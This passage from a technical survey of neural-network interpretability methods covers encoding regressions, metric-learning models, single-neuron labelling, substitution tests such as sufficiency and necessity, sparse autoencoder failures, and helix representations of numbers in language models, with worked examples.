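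Probes and encoding regressions disagree most in the fine-tuned networks. In the top layers of the speaker-tuned network, phonetics explained almost none of the variance in activations, but a probe still identified phones more accurately than always guessing the most common phone would. In the top layers of the transcription network, a probe could still identify the speaker, although speaker identity contributed very little to the regression.

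The result for the speaker-tuned network may not hold for other recordings. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned that network on the same 100-hour collection from which they sampled frames for the regression. They also tested a publicly available wav2vec2 network trained to identify speakers on a different collection, and its results were similar to the base network's. They suggest that the mismatch in recordings or a difference in fine-tuning could explain this.

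In their other experiment, Shen and colleagues tested whether networks encode grammar or only words that correlate with it. A linear classifier can predict a word's part of speech from its fastText vector with 62.8% accuracy, so the lexical and syntactic variables overlap. They found that in BERT and in the base and transcription versions of wav2vec2, removing the syntactic variables from the regression raised the unexplained variance even when the lexical ones remained. Removing the lexical variables raised it more in all three models, and both increases were larger in BERT.

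This result counts against the idea that syntax is decodable only because of the words, but it doesn't rule the idea out. The regression controls for a linear function of 100 numbers, not for the word itself, so part of speech could still improve the prediction by adding information about the word that those numbers miss. A stricter control would give each word in the vocabulary its own variable.

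### What the size of a contribution depends on

Shen and colleagues compressed the lexicon's 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic group, by keeping only the directions in which the word vectors vary most. The lexicon then kept about 57% of its original contribution to wav2vec2-base. With 10 numbers it kept about 29%. Much of the lexicon's lead over smaller groups may therefore come from having more numbers to fit with, so Shen and colleagues trust comparisons of one group across several networks more than comparisons between groups.

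The format of a variable also affects how much variance it explains. Phone probabilities explained more than a simplified version that recorded only one phone per frame, as expected, since that version discards the probabilities of all the other phones. A low score can therefore reflect a poor description of the right variable.

Removing a group also shrinks the regression, which might raise the error by itself. To test this, Shen and colleagues kept the group in place and shuffled its rows, so that each frame received the values of some other frame. The errors were almost the same as when they removed the group, so shrinking the regression was not a problem.

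Another limitation of removal is that it measures only the variance that the remaining groups cannot explain. Suppose an activation is $a+b$, where both variables are $+1$ or $-1$ and they agree 90% of the time, for a correlation of 0.8. The activation's variance is 3.6. Without $b$, the best prediction is $1.8a$, which leaves a variance of 0.36 unexplained. Removing either variable therefore lowers the variance explained by only 10 points, from 100% to 90%. Either variable can explain the other 80 points, so neither score includes them. Shen and colleagues partly address this by also removing pairs of groups. Their speaker and acoustic groups overlap little, since a classifier given only the acoustic measurements identifies the right speaker 6.1% of the time, against 0.4% for always guessing the most common speaker.

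### Predicting distances between activations

In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024) use a metric-learning encoding model, which predicts the distance between two activations instead of the activations themselves. They argue that many encoding studies miss information spread across coordinates because they fit each coordinate separately. This objection applies to studies that interpret each coordinate's score, but not to variance explained when it is computed from errors summed over the whole layer, because rotating the activations leaves that sum unchanged.

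For a pair of sentences $i$ and $j$, let $D_{ij}$ be the list of differences between them, with one entry per variable. The entry for tense is 0 if the sentences have the same tense and 1 if they don't. The entry for an ordered variable, such as word frequency, is the size of the difference. The predicted distance between the two activations is

$$\hat d_{ij}=\sqrt{D_{ij}^\top W D_{ij}} .$$

Each diagonal entry of the matrix $W$ is the weight of one variable, and the off-diagonal entries allow variables to interact. The researcher chooses $W$ to maximize the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances, which depends only on their rank order. The researcher then measures a variable's importance by shuffling its differences among the sentence pairs and recording how far the correlation falls on held-out sentences.

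There is a simple connection with ordinary regression. If an activation is a sum of perpendicular directions, each multiplied by a variable, then the squared distance between two activations is the sum, over the variables, of the squared difference in the variable times the squared length of its direction. The weights in $W$ then correspond to the variance that each variable contributes.

But the rank correlation discards some of this information. In the earlier example, where the activation is $(3a, b)$, two inputs are 2 apart if they differ only in $b$, 6 if they differ only in $a$, and about 6.3 if they differ in both. If the activation were $(1.1a, b)$, these distances would be 2, 2.2 and about 3, which have the same ranking. The fit would therefore assign $a$ the same importance in both cases, although $a$ explains 90% of the variance in the first and 55% in the second. With a dozen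 variables, the order of the distances constrains the weights much more tightly, but the importances are still not shares of variance.

The method shows the same gap between decoding and encoding that Shen and colleagues found. The group's earlier paper, *Metric Learning Encoding Models* (2024), tested BERT on generated sentences labelled for properties such as tense and whether the subject was singular or plural. A linear classifier could read each of the four most important properties almost perfectly from every layer, so classifier accuracy could not show which properties dominate a layer. The method's importance scores could show this because they differed between properties and between layers.

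Jalouzot and colleagues have since applied the method to 43 language models from ten families, including recent ones such as Qwen3. The models have 100 million to 14 billion parameters and include transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models, which process text token by token without attention layers. Jalouzot and colleagues tested them on 7,700 generated sentences with relative clauses, each labelled with 12 variables, and used the activation at the final token. Predicted and actual distances correlated at about 0.2 in the earliest and latest layers and at 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle ones, so the importances are much more meaningful for the middle layers.

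They then compared the models by how the importances change from layer to layer, and fitted a second metric-learning model to find which properties of the models predict the differences. Release date predicted them best, followed by model family. Parameter count, amount of training text and number of layers mattered less, and the type of architecture hardly mattered. For example, a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, had importances close to those of a layer in Mamba-790M, a state-space model. In both, the type of relative clause dominated. Relative clause type mattered little in a layer of Qwen3-4B, which is also a transformer and much closer to Pythia in size.

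The finding about families is weaker because Jalouzot and colleagues excluded four Pythia models based on their results under this method. Three small models had fits close to zero, and the fourth, with 2.8 billion parameters, had importances unlike those of neighbouring Pythia models. The researchers suspect that the copy of the fourth model was corrupted, but excluding a model because it differs from its family makes the family look more uniform. They also point out that a variable may have little importance for the layer as a whole even if a localized mechanism computes it perfectly.

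### Matching single neurons to labels

The simplest encoding test predicts one neuron's activations from one variable. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used this test to label neurons in the hidden layers of MLP blocks. They first looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They correlated every neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other models over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons, depending on model size, had close counterparts, and the researchers called these universal.

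They then wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit. For a neuron with activation $v$ and a label $y$ that is 1 for a fraction $\beta$ of tokens, the score is

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{Var}(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(v\mid y=1)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)} .$$

This is $R^2_{\max}$ for one coordinate and a single two-valued variable. If the group means are $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the score equals $\beta(1-\beta)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2/\mathrm{Var}(v)$.

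The researchers used the tests to sort many universal neurons into families. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word. Some neurons respond to a single letter and to tokens that begin with it, and there are such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Others respond to verb forms, plurals or negation. After finding one neuron that seemed to depend only on the previous token, the researchers shifted all the labels by one position and reran the tests. They found many more such neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6.

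The formula penalizes rare labels. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 on a word that makes up one token in a thousand and 0 on all other tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The word raises the activation by ten standard deviations, so a threshold on the activation would detect the word almost without error. But the variance between the groups is only about 0.025, compared with 0.25 within them, so the label explains 9% of the variance. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron doesn't respond to a rare property, because small fluctuations on the other tokens can add up to more variance than the response does.

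We also can't infer much about a layer from a high score for one of its neurons. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly universal neurons, which they expected to be the easiest to interpret. They take the small number of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour. In BERT, *Metric Learning Encoding Models* found that fitting many units together beat the typical single-unit fit in every layer. From layer 4 onward, however, a few single units did about as well as the combined fits. In layer 5, most units fell into clusters, each with one dominant property.

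*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tested whether universal neurons matter to the output by ablating them during training runs of five GPT-2 models. Ablation significantly increased both the loss and the KL divergence from the original predictions, and neurons in the first layer had a disproportionate effect. More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training.

### Using the residual to find a missing variable

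In the studies described so far, researchers chose their variables before fitting. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, also used regression to find variables they had missed, a procedure they call explanation via regression. The researcher fits the activations to functions of the input, subtracts the prediction, and plots what is left (the residual). If the residual shows a pattern, the researcher adds a variable to describe it and fits again.

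Engels and colleagues used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all seven starting days and durations of one to seven days. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In many layers, the activations at the token that names the starting day lie around a circle, with the days in order. The circle is visible when the activations are plotted on their first two principal components, the two directions in which they vary most. Engels and colleagues could change the answer by moving the activation to another day's place on the circle, so the models use the starting day's circle.

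At the last token, where Mistral has to produce the answer, the top principal components of its activations showed no clear pattern. Engels and colleagues therefore regressed the layer-25 activations on 14 yes-or-no variables, one for each starting day and one for each duration. In the first two principal components of the residual, the part the regression left unexplained, the answer days formed a very clear circle.

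Let $s$ be the starting day, numbered from 0 to 6, and $t$ the duration. The answer's position on the circle is the cosine and sine of $2\pi(s+t)/7$. For any fixed $s$, the answer falls on each of the circle's seven points once as $t$ varies, so its average position is the centre. The same is true for any fixed $t$. No sum of a function of $s$ and a function of $t$ can therefore predict any part of the answer's circle, so the regression removes everything the two inputs contribute separately and leaves the circle untouched. In a raw plot, the inputs' contributions hid the circle because they varied more.

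Engels and colleagues repeated the process on layers 17 to 29, adding functions one at a time and recording the variance explained after each step. The functions included circles for several variables and a separate term for a duration of one day ("tomorrow").

With only 49 prompts, variance explained on the fitted prompts is meaningful only if it exceeds what the same regression would explain if the activations were pure noise. Each set of seven yes-or-no variables adds six free coefficients per coordinate beyond the average, so the two sets add 12. On noise, these would explain on average 12/48, or 25%, of the variance. Adding seven variables for the answer day would raise this to 37.5%, while adding only a circle for the answer would raise it to about 29%. The circle in the residual is better evidence, because noise would be unlikely to put the days in order.

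They also used regression to argue that the MLP layers compute the answer and the attention heads don't. They took the ten attention heads that mattered most in patching experiments and fitted each head's output to the two inputs, with and without the answer. For heads before layer 25, adding the answer explained almost no more variance, even though the model has already computed the answer by then. The argument assumes that the answer would explain a noticeable share of the variance in the output of any head that helped compute it. A later study fitted the activations for numbers to a helix, which combines a circle with a straight line, and then put the fitted activations back into the network.

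A circle in the activations doesn't show how the model does the arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on similar questions about months. The model was always right when the starting month's number plus the number of months to add was at most 12, but only 55.0% of the time when the sum was higher. If the model found the answer by rotating around a circle, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. The paper argues that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition instead. But Engels and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and 78 of the 144 run past December. They counted only the model's highest-scoring month name as its answer, so the difficulty may depend on the model version, the range of questions or the scoring.

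### Simple variables take up more variance

All these methods favour variables that make activations differ a lot, but two variables can matter equally to a network's output and explain very different shares of the variance in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025, *Representation biases*) trained a small MLP to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs. One answer was a linear function of the inputs and the other was highly nonlinear. The network got both right on all the test inputs, and its last layer computed each answer as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activation. In that activation, the linear answer explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear answer only about 5%.

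Most individual units responded to the easy answer. Even units that carried information about the hard answer usually varied more with the easy one, so labelling each unit by its best-fitting variable would miss much of the information about the hard answer.

The experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024), which attributes the difference partly to the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple functions first, and what they learn first takes up more variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard question first, the difference shrank but did not disappear. Variables that were common in the training data also took up more variance than rare ones. The researchers found similar biases in transformers and in networks for images.

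Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear function in several ways, and the function's value does not fully describe any of them. Take XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs $p$ and $q$ is 1, and suppose all four input combinations are equally likely. A network could have one unit for "$p$ or $q$" and one for "$p$ and $q$", and subtract the second from the first. Another network could have one unit for "$p$ without $q$" and one for "$q$ without $p$", and add them. In both networks, the two units have a total variance of 0.375, and 0.25 of that is variance among inputs with the same XOR value. XOR therefore explains only a third of the variance in units that do nothing except compute it. If both units copied $p$, $p$ would explain all of their variance.

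The two XOR networks also can't completely predict each other's activations. The "or/and" network gives the same activation when only $p$ is 1 as when only $q$ is 1, while the "without" network gives different ones. Part of the gap in variance disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues allowed for all the ways of computing the hard answer, which they could do only because they knew them all in advance.

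Shen and colleagues find that acoustics contributes more to the variance in activations than speaker identity does. This ranking correctly describes what makes the activations differ, but it doesn't show that the network relies more on acoustics, which it may simply have learned earlier. Comparing one group of variables across networks removes the effect of the group's size, but the networks may still have learned the variables in a different order. The evidence about attention heads in Engels and colleagues' study has a similar weakness, because a head could write a small signal about the answer that later layers amplify.

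The same bias affects methods that compare distances between activations. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which compares two networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in each. By this measure, networks trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained separately on the same hard question did not look particularly similar to each other.

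Lampinen and colleagues accept that the difference in variance has consequences, such as how large a change in the activation must be to change the network's behaviour, but they object to treating variance as a measure of a variable's importance to the computation. They also doubt that a different metric would solve the problem. Ignoring variance altogether would give equal weight to directions that contain only noise, and in their network all but two dimensions of the final activation are irrelevant to the output.

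Interventions don't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually intervene on variables that regression or principal components have already picked out. A strong intervention on one variable can also mask another's contribution, making the tested variable look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of what the network does. In their example, a researcher who knew the network answers two questions would notice that the high-variance directions account for only one of the answers and keep looking for what accounts for the other.

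## Putting the predicted activations back into the network

To test whether a network relies on the part of the activation that the variables explain, researchers replace the activation with its prediction, as they do when measuring loss recovered. The input, weights and earlier layers stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the difference between the activation and its prediction.

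### Sufficiency and necessity

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe two tests of this kind. The sufficiency test replaces the activation $x$ with its prediction $\hat x$ and measures how well the network still does the task. The necessity test removes the prediction and keeps the remainder, so the later layers receive

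$$\mathbb{E}[\hat x]+(x-\hat x).$$

If the variables account for everything the task needs, the remainder should be useless, and the network should do as badly as it does under mean ablation. With $P$ for performance, the necessity score is

$$1-\frac{\lvert P_{\text{ablated}}-P_{\text{removed}}\rvert}{\lvert P_{\text{ablated}}-P_{\text{intact}}\rvert}.$$

A score of 1 means that removing the prediction reduces the network's performance as much as mean ablation does, and a score of 0 means that it doesn't reduce performance.

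In the earlier example, where the activation is $(3a, b)$ and the next layer uses only the second coordinate, the prediction from $b$ passes both tests and the prediction from $a$ fails both. A hypothesis can also pass only one test. Suppose both coordinates equal $b$ and the next layer outputs the sign of their sum. A hypothesis that covers only the first coordinate predicts $(b, 0)$, which passes the sufficiency test because the sign of the sum is still $b$. It fails the necessity test because the remainder $(0, b)$ gives the same answer. Now suppose the activation is $(b, c)$, with $b$ and $c$ independent, and the next layer outputs the product $bc$. With the prediction from $b$ alone, the layer always outputs 0, as it does under mean ablation, so the prediction fails the sufficiency test. The remainder $(0, c)$ also gives 0, so $b$ gets a perfect necessity score.

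### Encodings built from fillers and roles

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) reports an early substitution test on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. In each network, an encoder compressed a sequence of up to six digits into a single vector, and a decoder had to reproduce the sequence from that vector alone.

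Their hypothesis was that the vector is a sum with one term per digit. Each term combines a vector $f_i$ for the digit, called the filler, with a vector $r_i$ for its role, such as "third from the left". The tensor product $f_i\otimes r_i$ is the table of all products of an entry of $f_i$ with an entry of $r_i$. The prediction adds these tables up, writes the result as one long list and applies a linear map $M$:

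$$\hat x = M\,\mathrm{flatten}\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big).$$

McCoy and colleagues fitted the fillers, the roles and $M$ to minimize the distance between $\hat x$ and the encoder's real vectors. They then replaced the encoder with the fitted model and, without retraining the decoder, measured how accurately it did its task.

This is an additive encoding model, and the researcher's claim is the choice of roles. McCoy and colleagues tried six schemes: position counted from the left, position counted from the right, both positions together, the two neighbouring digits, position in a tree built over the sequence, and a single role for all digits, which ignores order. The table gives the accuracy after substitution for networks that read left to right, trained on four tasks.

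| Task | From left | From right | Both | Neighbours | Tree | No order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sequence | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Sort it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

Networks trained to copy mostly encode positions counted from the left, and networks trained to reverse encode positions counted from the right. The scheme with both positions can reproduce either one-sided scheme, so its high scores come partly from its flexibility. For sequences of up to six digits, it has 21 roles and each one-sided scheme has six. But extra roles don't guarantee a good score, since the scheme with neighbouring digits has up to 121 roles and reached only 0.28 on copying.

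The sorting row shows how a substitution test can fail to distinguish between schemes. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, so even a scheme with no positions scores 0.89.

The same thing probably happened with real sentences. McCoy and colleagues fitted their model to four networks that turn a sentence into a vector. They trained classifiers on the original vectors, for tasks such as rating the sentiment of film reviews, and measured how often the classifiers gave the same answer for the predicted vectors as for the originals. In most tasks a bag of words, which records the words without their order, did about as well as any other scheme. Order mattered more in judging whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, an encoder that reads a sentence along its parse tree, agreement on this task rose from 58% with a bag of words to 76% with tree positions.

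They also checked analogies between sentences, for example whether the difference between "I see now" and "I see" equals the difference between "you know now" and "you know". For all four encoders, the bag of words described these analogies worst. The vectors therefore contained some information about word order, but most of the classifiers didn't need it.

A failed substitution is harder to interpret than a successful one. None of the schemes McCoy and colleagues tried worked for networks that read and wrote in both directions, and they could not tell whether these networks used untested roles, a different kind of code, or no consistent code.

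Yeh and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), used substitution to measure the "completeness" of a set of concepts. Each concept is a direction in a layer's activation space, and an input's concept scores measure how similar its activations are to those directions. The researcher trains a map from the concept scores back to the activation space, runs the rest of the network on the result and records the accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0. Earlier scores showed only that a concept was related to the prediction, while completeness measures whether the concepts together are enough to produce it (*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, 2022). But the researcher trains the map to give the right output, not to match the activations, and Yeh and colleagues used a neural network with 500 hidden units as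 the map. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that for a yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output, the unscaled score depends only on how well one can guess the output from the concept. A concept that merely correlates with the network's output can therefore score well, regardless of what the layer represents.

### Three attributes in a name-completion task

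Makelov and colleagues applied sufficiency and necessity tests to GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task that Li and Janson used to compare ablations. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Wang and others had already traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others pass this information to the last token, and the name-mover heads copy the other name to the output.

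Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and the position, meaning which of the two comes first. Their hypothesis was that an activation in any of the 26 heads is the mean activation plus one vector for each attribute's value:

$$\hat x=\bar x+u_{\text{object}}+u_{\text{subject}}+u_{\text{position}}.$$

They call these vectors a supervised feature dictionary because the researcher supplies the labels. They computed the vectors from 20,000 prompts and tested them on 5,000 others, which used new names and a new sentence template.

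Makelov and colleagues calculated the vectors in two ways. The mean version averages the activations of all prompts that share a value, such as all prompts with Mary as the object, and subtracts the overall mean. The least-squares version fits all the vectors together to minimize the prediction error. The two versions agree when the attributes vary independently, as they do in this dataset, but the mean version counts shared information twice when the attributes are correlated. For the earlier activation $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ agree 90% of the time, the average activation is 1.8 when $a=1$ and also when $b=1$. The mean version therefore predicts 3.6 when both are 1, although the true value is 2. It explains 36% of the variance in this example, while least squares explains 100%. Makelov and colleagues recommend least squares in general but found that the mean version worked best on this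 dataset.

The mean vectors are also closely related to linear probes. With unlimited data, an attribute's mean vectors are all zero exactly when the best linear classifier for it does no better than a constant guess. So both methods detect the same attributes, and the lengths of the mean vectors also measure how much each attribute shifts the activation.

Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations of all the heads at one stage of the process together. They measured performance by the logit difference, the log-probability of the right name minus that of the repeated name. The supervised dictionaries did well on both tests. The network kept most of its logit difference with the predicted activations and lost most of it when the researchers removed the predictions.

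They also tested whether they could edit one attribute. To change the object from Mary to Anna, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Anna's. They compared the model's answer with its answer when they inserted the real activation from a prompt that differed only in that name. The two answers agreed more than 80% of the time. For the subject, this agreement is weak evidence that the edit worked, because the model often gave the same answer without it.

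Makelov and colleagues also tried the first, second and third names as the three attributes, but the resulting predictions preserved the model's behaviour poorly. The names contain the same information as the object, subject and position, since each set determines the other. The names probably did worse because position depends on whether the third name matches the first, and a sum of one vector per name can't express a match. Using two attributes that each combine a name with the position gave almost the same predictions as using the object, subject and position.

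Makelov and colleagues chose their attributes by relying heavily on Wang and others, who had already worked out what the heads do. They name this reliance as their main limitation, and add that a different set of variables could fit equally well and that they tested only one task in one model.

### What sparse autoencoders missed

Makelov and colleagues built the supervised dictionaries mainly as a standard for judging sparse autoencoders, which learn their dictionaries without labels. Autoencoders trained on prompts from the task did significantly worse than the supervised dictionaries on sufficiency and necessity, and those trained on ordinary web text did worse still.

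The gap was larger for editing. Because an autoencoder's features need not match the three attributes, Makelov and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which features to add and remove for each prompt, so as to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the changed prompt. With up to six changes, the task autoencoders could edit the position and, to a small extent, the object. The supervised dictionary always needed only one vector removed and one added. The web-text autoencoders often needed 32 changes or more.

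As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the task with the dictionary vectors frozen at random values. These did much worse than the ordinary task autoencoders but about as well as the ones trained on web text. Yet many features in the web-text autoencoders had clear interpretations, such as a particular name in a particular role. A feature can therefore be easy to label without giving much control over the model. Makelov and colleagues warn that they did not tune the autoencoders thoroughly, so more tuning might improve the results.

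They found two failures. One, which they call feature occlusion, is that an autoencoder learns the larger of two attributes and misses the smaller. In one name-mover head, removing either the object or the subject changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the autoencoders found a feature for almost every object name and for at most 22 of the 216 subject names, across wide ranges of dictionary size, sparsity penalty and training length.

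The supervised vectors for object names are slightly longer than those for subject names. To test whether this caused the problem, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a fraction of the object vectors from the activations and retrained the autoencoders. The more they subtracted, the more subject names the autoencoders found. The effect also appeared in artificial data made from random vectors with matching lengths, but there it disappeared under a looser standard for what counts as finding a feature. This resembles the bias that Lampinen and colleagues describe, in which variables with more variance hide others that matter as much. A supervised dictionary avoids this bias only if the researcher includes the variable with less variance.

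The other failure is over-splitting. Position has only two values, but the autoencoders often divided it into ten or more features, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident meaning. These features were more alike across training runs and datasets than expected by chance, so training noise doesn't fully explain them.

Makelov and colleagues reproduced over-splitting in artificial data with two clusters of points in 100 dimensions. They constructed an autoencoder with 1,000 random features that had a lower training loss than any autoencoder with one feature per cluster, at every sparsity penalty they tried. So an autoencoder's training can favour other features even when the labelled variable is exactly right.

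### Numbers on a helix

Each name in the indirect-object task needs its own vector because the names have no order, but numbers do, so a researcher can test a more compact hypothesis about them. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three language models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 in problems such as "37+25=". GPT-J answered 80.5% of all 10,000 problems correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

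They first looked for patterns in GPT-J's activations after its first layer. The direction of greatest variance was roughly a straight line in the number, and a Fourier analysis, which finds repeating patterns, showed strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They therefore predicted the activation for a number $a$ as a linear function of nine quantities:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

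Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination of a straight line and four circles a generalized helix. At each layer, they reduced the activations to their first 100 principal components and then fitted the helix's coefficients by regression.

This test is strict because the form of the map is restricted. These models process text from left to right, so with a fixed instruction at the start, the activation at the first number depends only on that number. There are just 100 different activations to predict, and a table with one entry per number would predict them perfectly. The helix predicts them from only nine functions of the number, one of which, $\sin(\pi a)$, is zero for every whole number.

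To test the fit, they gave the model a problem with a different first number, $a'+b$, and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for $a$. They recorded how much this raised the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the answer to the original problem, $a+b$, averaged over 100 pairs of problems that the model could solve. They repeated the procedure with the real activation and with three other predictions, which used the activation's first nine principal components, the circles without the straight line, and a polynomial in $a$ of degree nine. The table gives each method's result at its best layer in GPT-J.

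| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Principal components | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| $a-23$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ for $x$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

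For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real activation and the principal components achieved 74%. The first nine principal components explain at least as much variance as any other nine-dimensional approximation, including the helix, yet the helix preserved more of what GPT-J uses to add. But the principal components did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations probably contain structure beyond the helix that these tasks use.

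The controls suggest that the helix's success isn't just due to its flexibility. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20%, and a helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no useful effect. In a test similar to the necessity test, Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix's directions from the activation, which damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation did.

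In Pythia and Llama too, the helix and the circles beat the other predictions of the first number's activation at most fit sizes. The models differ more at the last token, where they produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark predicted the activation there from a helix in the sum $a+b$. At some layers of GPT-J, this nine-function prediction restored the answer better than 27 principal components did. The fit was weaker in Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama also uses other methods, perhaps because its MLP layers have a different design. That would be consistent with the finding in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds months by ordinary base-10 addition.

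Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating one number's circles by the other number's angle, like the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into an answer. They also supported this account by substituting predictions inside these components. GPT-J can still solve 80% of the problems when all but about 1% of its neurons are set to their means. When they replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with predictions from lines and circles in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

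GPT-J's errors also fit the account. Its wrong answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%, as one would expect if the ten-number circle were more reliable than the information that separates one ten from the next. The substitutions do not show how the MLP layers combine the two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the layers use identities such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$, but could not isolate this calculation in the network.

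### Activations the network never produces

A prediction can contain the right information and still put the network in a state that never occurs on real inputs. Least-squares predictions are prone to this because they average over everything the variables leave out. Suppose the activation is $(b, c)$, where $b$ and $c$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the next layer outputs $bc^2$. Since $c^2$ is always 1, the output is always $b$, so the hypothesis that only $b$ matters is correct. But $c$ averages to zero, so the least-squares prediction from $b$ is $(b, 0)$, which makes the output 0. Mean ablation also makes the output 0, so the correct hypothesis recovers none of the loss.

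A low score may therefore come from a missing variable or from an unusual activation. One remedy, based on the idea behind causal scrubbing, is to insert a real activation from another input with the same value of $b$ instead of an average. In the example, the network would then receive $(b, 1)$ or $(b, -1)$ and give the right output.

High scores are more reliable, because when the prediction replaces the whole activation, only information about the hypothesized variables can pass through that point. The network could still get other information by another route. In GPT-2 Small, for example, backup heads take over part of the name-copying when the usual heads fail. Comparing the result with mean ablation shows how much the other routes contribute, and replacing all the heads at one stage together blocks some of these routes.

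Replacing several activations one after another can push the later ones out of their normal range. This happened when Makelov and colleagues edited name-mover heads in layer 9 and then in layer 10, because the first edit had already changed the activations in layer 10 before they repeated it there. They avoided the problem by calculating all the edited activations in advance and inserting them together.

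The choice of performance measure matters too. On the remainder task in the table, the helix raised the logit of the right answer by 1.11, and the real activation raised it by 0.98. A prediction can't contain more information about $a$ than the real activation does, so the extra effect must come from something else, such as the loss of some part of the activation that lowers the right answer's logit. Kantamneni and Tegmark had a similar problem with GPT-J's neurons. Setting some of them to their means raised the average logit of the right answer without making the model more accurate, so they switched to accuracy for those experiments.

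### Edits that work through dormant directions

Replacing only part of an activation creates a different problem. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher changes the activation $x_B$ on one input so that its component along $v$ matches that of the activation $x_A$ on another input:

$$x_B+(v\cdot x_A-v\cdot x_B)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that changing a network's activations along $v$ can change the output as though the input had a different value of some variable, even when the network does not store that variable along $v$.

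Suppose a layer's activation is $(4a, 0)$, where $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the next layer reads only the second coordinate. The first coordinate varies with $a$ but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues would call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but never changes, so they would call it dormant. Now patch along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, taking $x_A=(4,0)$ and $x_B=(-4,0)$. The two components along $v$ differ by $8/\sqrt2$, and the patched activation is

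$$(-4,0)+\frac{8}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,4).$$

The second coordinate is now 4, a value it never takes on a real input, and the output changes. Replacing the whole activation with $(4,0)$ would have changed nothing. The patch has connected $a$ to the output through a path that the network doesn't normally use.

This can easily happen in the hidden layers of MLPs. In GPT-J, for example, each MLP has 16,384 hidden units but outputs only 4,096 numbers, so at least 12,288 dimensions of the hidden activation never reach the rest of the network. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the indirect-object task. They used gradient descent to search for a direction that changes the output in the intended way when patched. The direction they found seemed to encode which name came first, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task.

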